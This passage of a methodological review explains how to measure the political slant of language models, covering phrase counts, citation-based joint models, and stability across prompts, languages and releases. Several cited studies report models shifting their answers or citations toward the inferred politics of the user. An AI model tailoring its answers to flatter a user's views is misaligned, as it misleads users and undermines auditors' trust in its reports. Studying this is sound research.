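Measurement invariance between outlets and models means that both have the same γ0 and γ1. A measure based on phrases can transfer badly even between two kinds of human speech. Dutta, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news*, trained a model to predict legislators' voting positions from the two-word phrases in their speeches. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the actual positions in Congress, but only 0.225 with human ratings of slant on 250 segments of television news.

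Part of the drop is probably due to shorter texts, since a segment has only about 800 words, while Rozado scored a whole year of an outlet's articles. Another measure based on word choice, which estimates how easily a listener could guess the speaker's party, had a correlation of 0.82 with human ratings. Word-based measures can work for television, but a high correlation in Congress does not guarantee that they will.

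Chatbots may differ from television even more than television differs from Congress. Dutta and colleagues scored television segments from 0 for strongly liberal to 100 for strongly conservative, and eight yes-or-no features explained 73% of the variation in scores. They estimate that a segment that supports Democratic views, criticises Republican ones and blames Republicans for a problem scores about 23. A segment that supports Democratic views without the criticism or blame scores about 40, at the edge of the range they treat as neutral. A polite chatbot might argue for the same policies as a liberal presenter without attacking anyone. A measure that depends partly on attacks would place the chatbot too close to the centre, which amounts to a smaller γ1 for chatbots.

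Linguistic studies also suggest that models write in a register of their own. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, a 2026 paper on seven models in five registers, reports that training a model to follow instructions changes the linguistic features of its writing. The models' ranking by similarity to human writers also varied by register. A style correction that works for news articles might therefore fail for advice or conversation.

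Chatbots often hedge and present both sides, which makes phrase counts harder to interpret. For example, a chatbot might explain that supporters of a bill want to reduce "gun violence" while opponents worry about "government spending", using one phrase from each party's list without endorsing either view. Its score will depend on how many words it gives each side and whether it describes each side in that side's own terms. Frequent use of one party's phrases is a reasonable sign of sympathy in a newspaper, but in a chatbot's answer it may only mean that the user asked about that party's arguments.

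Words that a model repeats from the prompt can also affect its score. *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap*, a 2026 study, found that replies from Llama and Gemma models were closer in vocabulary to the preceding turn of a conversation than people's replies were. In Rozado's study, "voting rights" was both a topic in the prompts and a phrase on the Democratic list, so naming the topic moved a model's score towards the Democrats. Other topics may have had the opposite effect. Because every model wrote about the same topics, this is less of a problem for comparing models than for deciding whether they lean left at all. An analyst could remove the prompt's words from the phrase lists and check whether the scores change.

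Removing shared words would not remove shared viewpoints. Wang and colleagues found that Reddit comments probably written with a language model's help were closer to the stance of the post they answered than the commenter's usual position was. Summaries can also lean the same way as their source. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) reports that 9% of neutral articles from right-leaning outlets received right-leaning summaries and 1% received left-leaning ones. For neutral articles from left-leaning outlets, 6% of summaries leaned left and almost none leaned right. The effect is small, but a model that summarised mostly right-leaning outlets would appear more conservative than the same model summarising mostly left-leaning ones.

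One way to reduce these problems is to have models write news articles, the kind of text the measures were designed for. Trhlik and Stenetorp (2024), in *Quantifying Generative Media Bias with a Corpus of Real-world and Generated News*, gave nine models descriptions of 2,100 human-written news articles and had them generate 56,700 articles of their own. The human and generated articles therefore share the same subjects and genre. The instruction-tuned models showed a consistent political bias, and the base models behaved quite differently. However, a model's news writing may not have the same slant as its answers to users.

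Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, compared Grokipedia, which a model from xAI writes, with Wikipedia, which volunteers write. Both are encyclopedias, so the genre was the same. For each sentence in a politician's biography, a classifier estimated how likely the sentence's author was to support conservatives or liberals. These probabilities are small in encyclopedic prose, so Koch and Posztos interpreted only the differences between the two sites.

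In February 2026, Grokipedia's biography was further right than Wikipedia's for 89% of Republicans, while Democrats' biographies differed little on average between the two sites. Among 1,022 politicians with voting records in Congress, the more conservative the politician, the more conservative the biography's author appeared on both sites, and this relationship was about twice as steep on Grokipedia. Compared with Wikipedia, Grokipedia's biographies were further left for the most liberal politicians and further right for conservatives. An average over both parties would hide this pattern and suggest a general shift to the right.

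A count of partisan phrases from Congress partly supported this result. Republican phrases were more common in Grokipedia's biographies of Republicans than in Wikipedia's, but not in its biographies of Democrats. Koch and Posztos warn that their classifier cannot distinguish taking a politician's side from describing the politician's views, so a biography that describes those views in more detail could also get a more partisan score. The pattern held in the third of the biographies whose lengths were most similar on the two sites, so length alone is an unlikely explanation. Grokipedia may still devote a larger share of its biographies to politicians' opinions, and Koch and Posztos conclude that people or software would have to label individual sentences to find out.

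## Using the sources a model cites as behavioural data

A joint model that includes language models needs behavioural data to replace shared commenters. Researchers can record who uses a language model, how often its answers match those of other models, and which news outlets it cites when it searches the web. Citations are the most promising of these because they link language models directly to outlets whose positions researchers can already estimate, but they depend heavily on what the search tool finds.

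### What each kind of data would measure

An analyst with records of who uses which chatbot could build an audience-duplication network of models. The network's main dimension would indicate slant only if people preferred chatbots that share their views, as newspaper readers tend to prefer like-minded papers. People may instead use whichever chatbot their employer pays for or their phone came with. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) analysed 1,534 comparisons in which a user chose between two answers that both cited news. The political leaning of the cited outlets was not significantly related to the user's choice, though most questions in the wider dataset were not about politics.

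Unlike a newspaper, a chatbot can also adapt to its user. Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, asked six current models from OpenAI and Anthropic about the 2026 US midterm elections and varied a short stored memory about the user. When the memory identified the user as a Republican, the models' first three citations moved right, by the equivalent of replacing one left-leaning source with a right-leaning one in about one in five answers. A model that slanted its answers towards each user's politics could attract equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. A measure based on its users would then put it in the middle, even if most of its answers were slanted.

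Models can agree for many reasons besides politics. Two models that each refuse 90 of 100 questions must both refuse at least 80 of them, whatever they would say about the rest. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026) found in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* that models with strong preferences among sources ranked them in similar orders, and suggest that shared training data may be the reason. A network of models also contains no people or outlets of known politics, so the analyst cannot tell from it which end of its main dimension is the left. If the analyst computes text scores from the same answers, agreement is not really a second source of data.

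Citations record a choice among outlets. Counting how often each model cites each outlet gives a table like the one of readers and outlets, with models in place of readers. The counts measure which outlets the whole system relies on, both its language model and its search tool.

### What audits of AI search have found

Yang used a public dataset of 24,069 conversations from March to May 2025, in which people compared 12 search-enabled models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. The answers contained 366,087 citations, of which 32,865 (9%) were to 1,795 news domains. Yang used political leaning scores from DomainDemo, which rates sites by the politics of the Twitter users who shared them, and classed domains scoring below −0.33 as left-leaning and those above 0.33 as right-leaning.

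| Company | Left-leaning | Centre | Right-leaning | Share going to the top 20 outlets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14.5% | 85.2% | 0.3% | 67.3% |
| Google | 26.3% | 72.8% | 0.8% | 31.9% |
| Perplexity | 23.6% | 75.2% | 1.2% | 28.5% |

(Yang's text gives the centre shares of Google and Perplexity the other way round, but then Google's three shares would add up to 102%.)

Left-leaning outlets far outnumber right-leaning ones at all three companies, but the centre category is wide. A score of −0.33 means that Democrats were about twice as likely as Republicans to share the site, so the New York Times, CNN and the Guardian all count as centre. The scores also come from American users, which puts the Chinese portal Sina and the Indian newspaper The Hindu on the left. These scores are weak evidence of where either outlet stands in its own country's politics.

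Models from different companies cite quite different outlets. OpenAI's models gave 22.8% of their news citations to Reuters and 12.2% to the Associated Press, while the outlet Google's models cited most, indiatimes.com, received 4.3% of theirs. Yang compared the models' lists of cited outlets by cosine similarity, which ranged from 0.82 to 0.99 for models from the same company and from 0.11 to 0.58 for models from different companies. Models from one company may share training data and a search system, and these scores can't show which matters more.

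Ordinary search engines also list sites that lean left on average. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, sent 55,936 queries to six AI search engines and to Google and Bing. The average site that each of the eight cited or listed was left of centre, according to Media Bias/Fact Check ratings. Some of the lean in AI citations could therefore come from the pages that search engines rank highly.

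*Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) found a lean in the other direction. The study tested a University of Iceland service that answers questions about the European Union, ahead of a referendum on resuming accession talks. One of Google's Gemini models answered 287 questions with web search. The researchers used a national survey of media use to score each outlet by the share of its audience on the right minus the share on the left.

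The answers contained 153 references to outlets in the survey. The average skew of these references was +0.17, compared with about zero for the population, and 57% were to outlets with right-leaning audiences. The system never cited the public broadcaster RÚV, the country's most widely used news source.

Einarsson and colleagues got a different result in a second run, which put the same questions to the same model with the same search plug-in and a nearly identical prompt. The average skew was −0.01, and the model cited RÚV 50 times. The runs were a few days apart, and they also differed in how citations were collected. In the second run the model returned them in a structured list, whereas the deployed service's references came from lists that the model wrote into its answers. When the researchers removed a list of trusted sites from the prompt, the skew was still −0.01 and the model again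 cited RÚV 50 times.

So the +0.17 describes one configuration of the service, not Gemini in general. In the notation x_mc, the condition c has to include the search tool and the way the system reports its sources.

### A proposed joint model

None of these audits estimates an ideal point. The data they collect would fit into a joint model of language models and outlets, but this is a proposed design and not an established method. In it, the number of times model m cites outlet j follows a Poisson distribution with

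log rate = a_m + b_j − (x_m − x_j)²

Here a_m reflects how many citations the language model gives overall, and b_j is the outlet's availability, or how readily it turns up regardless of the language model's slant. The outlet's position x_j comes from fitting the model of shared commenters to audience data. The language model's position x_m also determines its expected text score, through the text equation already used for outlets.

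It would be safer to estimate the outlets' positions first and then hold them fixed, while allowing for their uncertainty. Otherwise a large set of citations could shift the outlets' estimated positions to fit the models.

Suppose a model cites an outlet at −1 80 times and an equally available outlet at +1 20 times. The terms a_m and b_j cancel in the ratio, which leaves

log(80/20) = (x − 1)² − (x + 1)² = −4x

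The model's position is therefore −0.35. If the first outlet is more available, part of the 4-to-1 ratio comes from availability, and the model's implied position moves right:

| Availability of the left outlet relative to the right one | Implied position of the model |
|---|---|
| Half | −0.52 |
| Equal | −0.35 |
| Twice | −0.17 |
| Four times | 0 |
| Eight times | +0.17 |

Random variation in these counts gives the estimate a standard error of about 0.06. Misjudging relative availability by a factor of two shifts the estimate by 0.17, nearly three times as much. With 8,000 and 2,000 citations, the standard error would fall to 0.006, but the same mistake would still shift the estimate by 0.17.

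Adding text would do little to correct this. Even with the favourable values from the simulation by Casarin and colleagues, a text score estimates a position with a standard error of about 0.29, so a joint estimate gives the citations more than 20 times the weight of the text score. Suppose the model's true position is 0, the text score is also 0, and the left outlet is four times as available. An analyst who assumed equal availability would get a joint estimate of −0.33.

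The formula also assumes that language models respond to political distance as strongly as Facebook commenters do. If they respond half as strongly, the same 80 and 20 citations imply a position of −0.69. An analyst could estimate the strength of the response, but would need citations to at least three outlets at different positions and a good measure of each outlet's availability.

Another assumption is that the citations and the text score are independent once the position is fixed. This can fail if a language model scores the answers with outlet names left in, because the text score could then partly repeat the citation data. *Measuring and Mitigating Media Outlet Name Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models are biased towards the known leanings of named outlets, and examines how this affects their predictions of political bias. Removing outlet names and links before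 scoring would reduce the problem.

### Why availability is hard to separate from slant

An analyst who doesn't know the outlets' availability and has to estimate it from the citations can learn how far apart the language models are, but not where they stand among the outlets. This is true even when audience data fix the outlets' positions, because moving every language model to the right by the same amount has the same effect on the expected counts as making right-leaning outlets more available, once the a_m terms adjust.

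For example, suppose a second model cites each of the two outlets 50 times. If the outlets' relative availability is the same for both models, the first model is 0.35 to the left of the second, whatever that availability is. But if the first model's search tool makes the left outlet four times as available as the other, while the second model's tool makes them equally available, both models are at 0 and the apparent difference between them comes entirely from the search tools.

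Search rankings are one reason why availability differs. Zhang and colleagues found that when an AI search engine cited a domain that also appeared in ordinary results for the same query, the domain most often ranked first in those results. Ordinary results are a poor stand-in for what an AI system retrieved, because only 38% of the domains in the study appeared in both kinds of search. An AI system may split a question into several searches and retrieve pages that the user's wording would not have found. *Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure* (Minici, Consonni and colleagues, 2025) describes this kind of source selection as more opaque than that of ordinary search engines.

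The wording of the question also matters. *Social and Political Framing in Search Engine Results* (2025) found that right-leaning queries returned more left-leaning sources than neutral or left-leaning queries did. One explanation it offers is that left-leaning outlets write more about their political opponents than about their allies. If so, a chatbot asked mostly conservative questions could appear further left than the same chatbot asked mostly liberal ones.

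Some outlets are also more available because they have written about the subject. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, asked search-enabled GPT models to check about 6,100 claims that PolitiFact had already checked. The models' citations were most concentrated at a leaning of −0.3, which is PolitiFact's own score. The choice of claims made that site unusually relevant. The citations still leaned left when the researchers excluded PolitiFact, but the paper does not settle whether the cause is the model, the search system or the supply of reliable sources.

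Paywalls and blocked crawlers can shift a model's citations to the left or right. A search tool may see only the headline and a few lines of a paywalled article, and publishers can block an AI company's crawler. If more left-leaning than right-leaning publishers restricted access in these ways, a model's citations would move right even if the model hadn't changed.

Companies also differ in their licensing deals. By the time of Yang's data, OpenAI had content agreements with the Associated Press, the Financial Times, Axios, Time and The Atlantic. Those five received about 31% of the OpenAI models' news citations. Yang did not measure the effect of such deals, and the models may also cite these outlets often for other reasons.

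Yang's figures also suggest that a single left-right position per model would not account for the citations, even if outlets were equally available to all three companies' models. OpenAI's models had the lowest ratios of both left-leaning and right-leaning citations to centre citations. The first ratio would place them furthest right of the three companies, but the second would place them furthest left. Differences in availability or a strong preference for news agencies could produce this pattern.

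### Holding the search results fixed

Experimenters can avoid much of the problem by choosing the sources they give the model. For each of five election questions, Hagar gave all six models the same ten search results in varying order. Three came from left-leaning publishers, three from centrist ones and three from right-leaning ones, and the tenth contained a false claim or conspiracy theory. AI systems had cited most of the articles in their answers. For three questions, they had cited too few right-leaning articles for a balanced set, so Hagar had to search for more.

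All six models still leaned left in their first three citations when they had no memory about the user. Hagar scored each answer by subtracting the number of left-leaning articles from the number of right-leaning ones and dividing by the number cited. The averages ranged from −0.10 for Claude Fable 5.1 to −0.36 for GPT-6.1 Sol. A score of −0.36 means about one more left-leaning than right-leaning article per answer. Each average comes from only 50 answers, ten per question, so it is weak evidence about other subjects.

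In controlled data like these, a model either cites a displayed article or does not, so a logistic citation equation would suit the data better than a Poisson one. The Claude models cited an average of 6.4 to 7.3 of the ten results, compared with 2.6 to 3.1 for the GPT models. When a model cites most of the results, its choice of sources provides little information about its slant, and the order of its citations may be more informative.

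Articles in a balanced list can still differ in how useful they are. Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, controlled for this more closely by using 1,340 pairs of left- and right-leaning articles about the same events. Human raters checked a sample of the pairs and judged the two articles equally relevant in 94% of them. Five older models gave the left-leaning articles between 52.5% and 55.3% of their citations.

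If the outlets were at −1 and +1, those shares would imply positions between about −0.02 and −0.05, very close to the middle. But the models could cite both articles in an answer, which pulls the shares towards one half, so the result is better evidence that a preference exists than of how large it is.

Dai and colleagues also removed and swapped the outlets' names, and concluded that the preference came from the names, not the content. Khan and colleagues had models choose one of three articles for each of 3,855 news events and reached a similar conclusion. Switching the outlet labels noticeably changed which articles the models chose, and telling the models not to be biased did little to help.

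A model's preference for certain outlet names could reflect politics or the outlets' reputations. In some of their other tests, Khan and colleagues asked models to choose the story with higher journalistic standards. In Yang's data, roughly 90% to 96% of each company's news citations with a quality rating went to outlets rated high in quality. If those outlets also have more Democratic audiences, a model that chose sources only by reputation would get a left-leaning position. The joint model could include a separate term for quality, but quality would be hard to distinguish from slant if few right-leaning outlets in the data had high ratings.

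Developers could make ordinary citations more useful by recording every page their search tools return. Analysts could then estimate how likely a model is to cite a page it has seen, which controls for differences in what the tools found. This estimate would still leave out any slant in the search terms the model wrote.

### What citations leave out

A model can cite a partisan article without adopting its framing, for example to source a date, report one side's argument, or correct a mistake. In Hagar's experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 cited the article with the false claim or conspiracy theory in 24% of its answers when it had no memory about the user. Hagar notes that such citations do not necessarily mean that the model endorses the claim. A model can also change the tone of what it cites. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* found less political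 bias in AI summaries than in the original articles. A position based on citations could therefore differ from the slant a reader would see in the answer.

Many cited sites also have no known political position. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) could match only 18.7% of the references in Google's AI Overviews to a rating from Media Bias/Fact Check. Most of the others may have little to do with politics, but without them the estimate covers only a small part of what the system relies on.

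Answers without citations provide no citation data. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 82% of Grok's answers and 38% of Gemini's cited no website. If a model searches for election news but answers questions about abortion or gun control from what it learned in training, its citations provide data only on how it handles news. The joint model could still estimate a position for the other answers, but it would have to use the text equation alone and assume that the language model's slant is the same whether or not it searches.

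## Whether a position holds across prompts, versions and languages

Someone comparing two models' estimated positions usually wants to know whether the gap between them would remain if the questions were reworded, the user wrote in Spanish, or the developer released an update.

### Splitting a position into parts

An additive model treats the score of a single answer as a sum of effects:

score = μ + M_m + V_mv + P_p + L_l + (MP)_mp + (ML)_ml + e

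Here μ is the average score over everything in the test. M_m is the distance of model m from that average, and V_mv is the distance of release v from the model's own average. P_p and L_l are the effects of prompt p and language l that all models share. The interaction (MP)_mp is the extra effect that prompt p has on model m, and (ML)_ml is the extra effect that language l has on it. The last term, e, contains sampling noise and any interactions that the formula leaves out.

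If the effects are independent, their variances add up to the variance of the scores, and an analyst can calculate the share that comes from the model. The table uses invented variances that sum to 1 for a single answer. Averaging over 20 prompts divides the prompt variance by 20, and averaging over five languages divides the language variance by five.

| Source of variance | One answer | 20 prompts in English | 2,000 prompts in English | 20 prompts in each of five languages |
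|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Release | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Prompt | 0.20 | 0.010 | 0.000 | 0.010 |
| Language | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| Model × prompt | 0.20 | 0.010 | 0.000 | 0.010 |
| Model × language | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| Noise | 0.30 | 0.015 | 0.000 | 0.003 |
| Share due to the model | 10% | 30% | 33% | 49% |

Going from 20 to 2,000 English prompts barely raises the share of variance due to the model, because adding English prompts doesn't reduce the variance from languages and releases. Using five languages raises that share much more, with only 100 answers.

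In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) accounts for the variation that design choices such as prompt wording add to tests of language models. In his applications to safety and ideology, the usual standard errors, which ignore this variation, were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones.

When two models answer the same prompts in the same language, any effect the prompts and language have on both models equally cancels out of the comparison. But a prompt or language can also shift one model more than the other, so changing either can reverse the models' order on the scale.

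*Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) used about 74,000 passages to estimate how much of the variance came from each source. Eleven models wrote about 14 topics in 16 languages, each time producing a case for a position, a case against it and a neutral account. A classifier trained on the model's own cases for and against then placed its neutral passages between the two. Differences among passages on the same topic by the same model in the same language, mostly due to the wording of the prompt, made up 88% of the variance. Of the remaining 12%, language and its interactions accounted for 62%, topic for 26% and everything to do with the model for 12%. The choice of model therefore explained only about 1.4% of the variance among individual passages.

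That figure is low partly because each model supplies its own two poles. If everything a model writes leans left by the same amount, its neutral point does not move. The study therefore measures how consistently models place neutral text between their own arguments, but provides little information about how far apart their slants are.

The language effect also varied in direction. Nearly all of it was an interaction with topic, so an analyst could not correct the scores by subtracting a fixed amount for, say, Thai.

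A single number per model is reasonable when the model's own term is large compared with its interactions, because the model then keeps roughly the same place under most conditions. For each question, *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) calculates the standard deviation of a model's answers over ten repeated runs, of its answers over 30 wordings of the prompt, and of the average answers across models. These figures allow a practical check, because a ranking on a question means little if rewording the question moves one model further than the models differ from one another.

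A single number can be enough for a narrow purpose. A government agency that will use one release of a model, in English, with fixed instructions needs only the model's position under those conditions. For a general description of a product with millions of users, it is safer to report separate positions by topic, language and type of user, with the spread around each.

### How the answers depend on who is asking

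In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel kept the questions fixed and varied the person asking. They collected 30,990 responses from six models to three instruments: the Political Compass Test, Pew Research Center's political typology quiz, and 1,540 questions from Pew's American Trends Panel. The panel questions let them compare each model's answers with those of Democrats and Republicans.

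All six models leaned left on all three instruments when given no information about the user. Törnberg and Schimmel then added a sentence, such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question," before each of the 500 panel questions that most divide the parties.

| Who is asking | Share of questions on which the models answered more like Democrats |
|---|---|
| Nobody specified | 70–77% |
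| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

The conservative sentence lowered the share by 28 to 62 percentage points, depending on the model, while the progressive sentence raised it by 10 to 17 points. Törnberg and Schimmel also measured the shifts by Wasserstein distance, which is how far one set of answers would have to move along the ordered options to match another. The average shift was 0.081 rightward and 0.010 leftward, a ratio of about eight to one.

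They attribute the asymmetry to what the models infer about the user. In a follow-up on 30 very divisive questions, they asked the models which answer the user wanted to hear. The models chose the Democrat-coded answer 75% of the time when the prompt did not identify the user, 87% when it identified a progressive Democrat and 19% when it identified a conservative Republican. On this reading, the models already take the ordinary test prompt to come from someone who wants a liberal answer, so part of the measured left lean is an adjustment to that person, and telling the models that the user is a progressive adds little.

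A ceiling could produce the same asymmetry. A model that sides with Democrats on 74% of questions can move at most 26 points further left but 74 points to the right. At the midpoint of each range in the table, the models used about 60% of the available room in both directions. The ratio of eight is also sensitive to small changes, because its denominator is very small. When Törnberg and Schimmel averaged four runs, the leftward shift fell from 0.010 to zero, although all six models still moved further right than left.

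Törnberg and Schimmel also found that the models that started furthest left moved furthest right for a conservative user (correlation 0.80). This is evidence against the idea that strongly left-leaning models resist conservative users. But they acknowledge that a ceiling effect would produce the same correlation, since models that start further left have more room to move right. The correlation therefore cannot show that the models were initially adjusting to an imagined liberal user.

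Some of their other results suggest that the lean does not depend much on the models imagining a liberal user. The answers to the 30 questions hardly changed when they introduced the user as an ordinary American, a student or a retiree. The largest shift was 0.035, compared with 0.47 for the conservative Republican. When the models described the likely user behind the ordinary prompt, 94% of the descriptions mentioned a researcher, pollster or similar figure, but this person's politics averaged 3.9 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), almost exactly in the middle.

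Whichever explanation is right, a test with an anonymous user doesn't reliably show how a model will answer someone who says they are conservative. The sentence about the user may also act partly as an instruction to answer like a conservative, and Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this likely contributes to the shift. The shift might be smaller for users who reveal their politics during a conversation.

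Users can also signal their politics through vocabulary. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of questions that differed only in contested terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". On average, seven open-weight models switched sides in 16.9% of pairs and three closed models in 4.2%. The closed models differed widely on multiple-choice questions, where GPT-6 Luna switched sides in 20.9% of pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in at most 0.9%. Because two models with the same average position can treat users quite differently, Macmillan-Scott and colleagues recommend reporting a model's susceptibility to wording alongside its baseline.

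Language models may be becoming more susceptible to political cues in the prompt. Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues (2026), in *Political Plasticity*, put a few politically slanted questions and answers into the user's prompt before asking a new question. Newer and larger models shifted in the expected direction more reliably than small, older ones. But when the researchers reversed the questions so that "yes" became the conservative answer, most of the models in that test shifted in unexpected ways. Some of the apparent adaptation may therefore have been a response to the format of the examples.

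A long conversation alone does not seem to shift a model's political position much. In *PoliticsBench* (2026), eight models took part in four-stage role-played conversations, and no model's average moved more than 8.5 points on a 200-point scale between the first stage and the last.

### The same questionnaire in three languages

Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, gave the Political Compass Test to five models in English, Spanish and French. The test uses 62 statements to place each model on two axes. Lower scores mean further left on the economic axis and more libertarian on the social axis. The table shows averages over four runs.

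| Model | Economic: English | Spanish | French | Social: English | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −5.65 | −3.53 | −0.87 | −3.87 | −3.23 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4o | −5.68 | −5.75 | −6.62 | −5.28 | −6.74 | −7.69 |
| GPT-5.2 | −5.71 | −5.81 | −7.43 | −6.09 | −6.67 | −6.92 |
| Qwen-2.5 | −6.28 | −6.28 | −5.96 | −6.03 | −6.44 | −6.65 |
| Mistral Large | −4.87 | −6.59 | −6.18 | −5.35 | −6.55 | −7.39 |

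Every model is on the economic left in every language, and all are on the libertarian side except GPT-3.5 in French. Random variation between runs cannot explain the larger differences, because the standard deviation was below 0.5 for 27 of the 30 coordinates. The largest was 0.87, for GPT-3.5's economic score in French.

The order of the models is much less stable. Switching from English to Spanish or French reverses the order of four or five of the ten pairs of models, depending on the language and axis. Some of these reversals mean little because the models are close together. For instance, GPT-4o and Mistral Large are only 0.06 apart on the English social axis.

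The share of variance due to each factor also depends strongly on which models are included. Across the 15 economic coordinates, the model accounts for 54% of the variation, language for less than 1%, and their interaction, which here includes noise, for 45%. Without GPT-3.5, the shares are 7%, 38% and 55%, respectively. A claim such as "language matters more than the model" therefore holds only for a particular set of models and languages.

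To check whether the official translations were responsible for the shifts, Levy Yeyati and colleagues used the translation program DeepL to produce new Spanish and French versions. Of the 13 shifts that had not depended on a few questions, 12 kept their direction and remained robust.

Rewording the questionnaire within each language made more difference. GPT-3.5's economic score had been 2.1 points further right in Spanish than in English, but the gap disappeared with the new wording. The gap between French and English shrank from 4.8 points to 2.6, with the French score still further right. The French gap is therefore fairly robust, while the Spanish one may have come from the phrasing.

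Other studies find smaller effects. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models in 14 languages and averaged over 300 combinations of language, instructions, answer format and other features. The coordinates varied by language with a standard deviation of about 0.5 to 0.8 points on a scale from −10 to +10, so some pairs of languages will differ by more than that. Levy Yeyati and colleagues report that Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2026) found very few significant differences among five Western European languages when they used statements from voting advice websites.

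### Anchors that work in more than one language

Even an accurate translation can change what a question measures. A word for "authority" or "the market" may sound neutral in one language and charged in another, which makes agreement more or less likely whatever the respondent's political position. In the vote model, this changes the question's α. The same policy can also divide the parties in one country but hardly divide them in another, which changes the question's loading η.

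Suppose a question asks whether the state should guarantee health care for everyone. In the first country, α is 0 and η is −2, so someone at −1 is about 7 times as likely to say yes as someone at +1. In the second country, nearly everyone agrees, with α at 3 and η at −0.5, so someone at −1 is only 1.05 times as likely to say yes. A model that answers yes in both languages would look clearly left-wing under the first country's coefficients, but under the second country's its answer would show almost nothing about its politics.

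The meaning of left and right also varies between countries. Economic and religious conflicts coincide in some party systems and cut across each other in others, and a view that is mainstream in one country can be radical in another. Debevc and colleagues therefore warn against treating the centre of the Political Compass as a universal average. Nor does the language of a prompt identify a country, since a Spanish prompt could come from Madrid, Mexico City or Miami, which all have different political centres.

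To put English and Spanish answers on one scale, researchers need anchor questions with the same α and η in both languages, that is, without differential item functioning. They cannot establish this from the model's answers alone, because a change in the question would look the same as a change in the model's behaviour, so they also need data from people. If bilingual respondents answer both versions and give more conservative answers in Spanish, the translation is the likely cause, although people may also adjust their answers a little to the language they are using. Surveys in each country can then show whether the question separates left-wing from right-wing respondents equally well in both.

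Few questions are likely to pass both tests. Analysts could instead anchor each language to local actors, as the study of Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish motions did with political parties. A model's position among local parties is easy to interpret, but combining results from several countries into one number would require placing the parties on a common scale, which expert surveys do only approximately.

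### Changes from one release to the next

In the study by Levy Yeyati and colleagues, testing only in English would have missed a change in the economic scores of OpenAI's models that appeared in French. The English scores of GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 are within 0.07 points of one another, but the French scores fell from −0.87 to −6.62 and then to −7.43.

Other evidence suggests that change between releases is common and has no steady direction. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) scores how consistently models treat politically opposed requests, which is related to slant but distinct from it. The average score was 64.7% for GPT-5, 43.0% for GPT-5.2 and 57.2% for GPT-5.5. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) held the same conversations about abortion with Grok 3 in February 2026 and Grok 4.3 in July. The two releases differed in which users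 they answered and in the positions they took.

A model can also change while its name stays the same. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) found sudden shifts in the answers of models that had no access to the web. A shift on 2 October 2024 affected only GPT-4o and coincided with OpenAI switching that name to a newer version. The study found no clear cause for the earlier shifts in September.

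Before attributing a difference to a new version, researchers need to know how often the old version's answers change when a question is repeated. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses this comparison of a version with itself as a null test. It cites earlier work in which repeating a question to the same version changed the answer 2.8% of the time for GPT-3.5 and 7.0% for GPT-4. If 6% of answers change after an update, that may be a real shift for a model with a 2.8% rate but is unremarkable for one with a 7.0% rate.

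A provider may also make a model cheaper to run through quantization, which stores the model's internal numbers with fewer bits. Debevc and colleagues compared 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions of their eight models. Quantization had the smallest effect of the factors they varied, much smaller than the effects of instructions, language and answer format. Their models have at most 32 billion parameters, so the result may not extend to the largest commercial systems.

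An apparent move away from the centre may not reflect a change in an underlying political view. In the same study, the smallest Gemma model scored close to zero, but its individual answers pointed left or right no more consistently than chance. Larger models in both families scored further to the left. If a developer replaced a weak model with a stronger one, the score could move from 0 to −3 because the new model responds to the content of the questions.

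### Keeping the scale fixed over time

A model's score can change because the model has changed or because the scale has moved, which happens whenever researchers refit it to new models and questions. To keep the scale fixed, researchers use anchor prompts, which repeat the same questions with the same wording and settings, and they hold each question's α and η at their original values so that only the model's position can change.

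Several anchors with different loadings can also help distinguish a change in a model's political position from a change in its tendency to say yes. In the table, the model starts at 0 and every question has an α of 0. The third column shows the probability of a yes if the model moves left to −0.5. The last column shows the probability if its position stays at 0 but it becomes more likely to say yes to every question, which adds 0.5 to each α.

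| Loading of the anchor question | Before the update | Model moves to −0.5 | Model says yes more readily |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| −1 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

If the questionnaire contained only the last question, the two changes would look identical. With all three, they are easy to tell apart.

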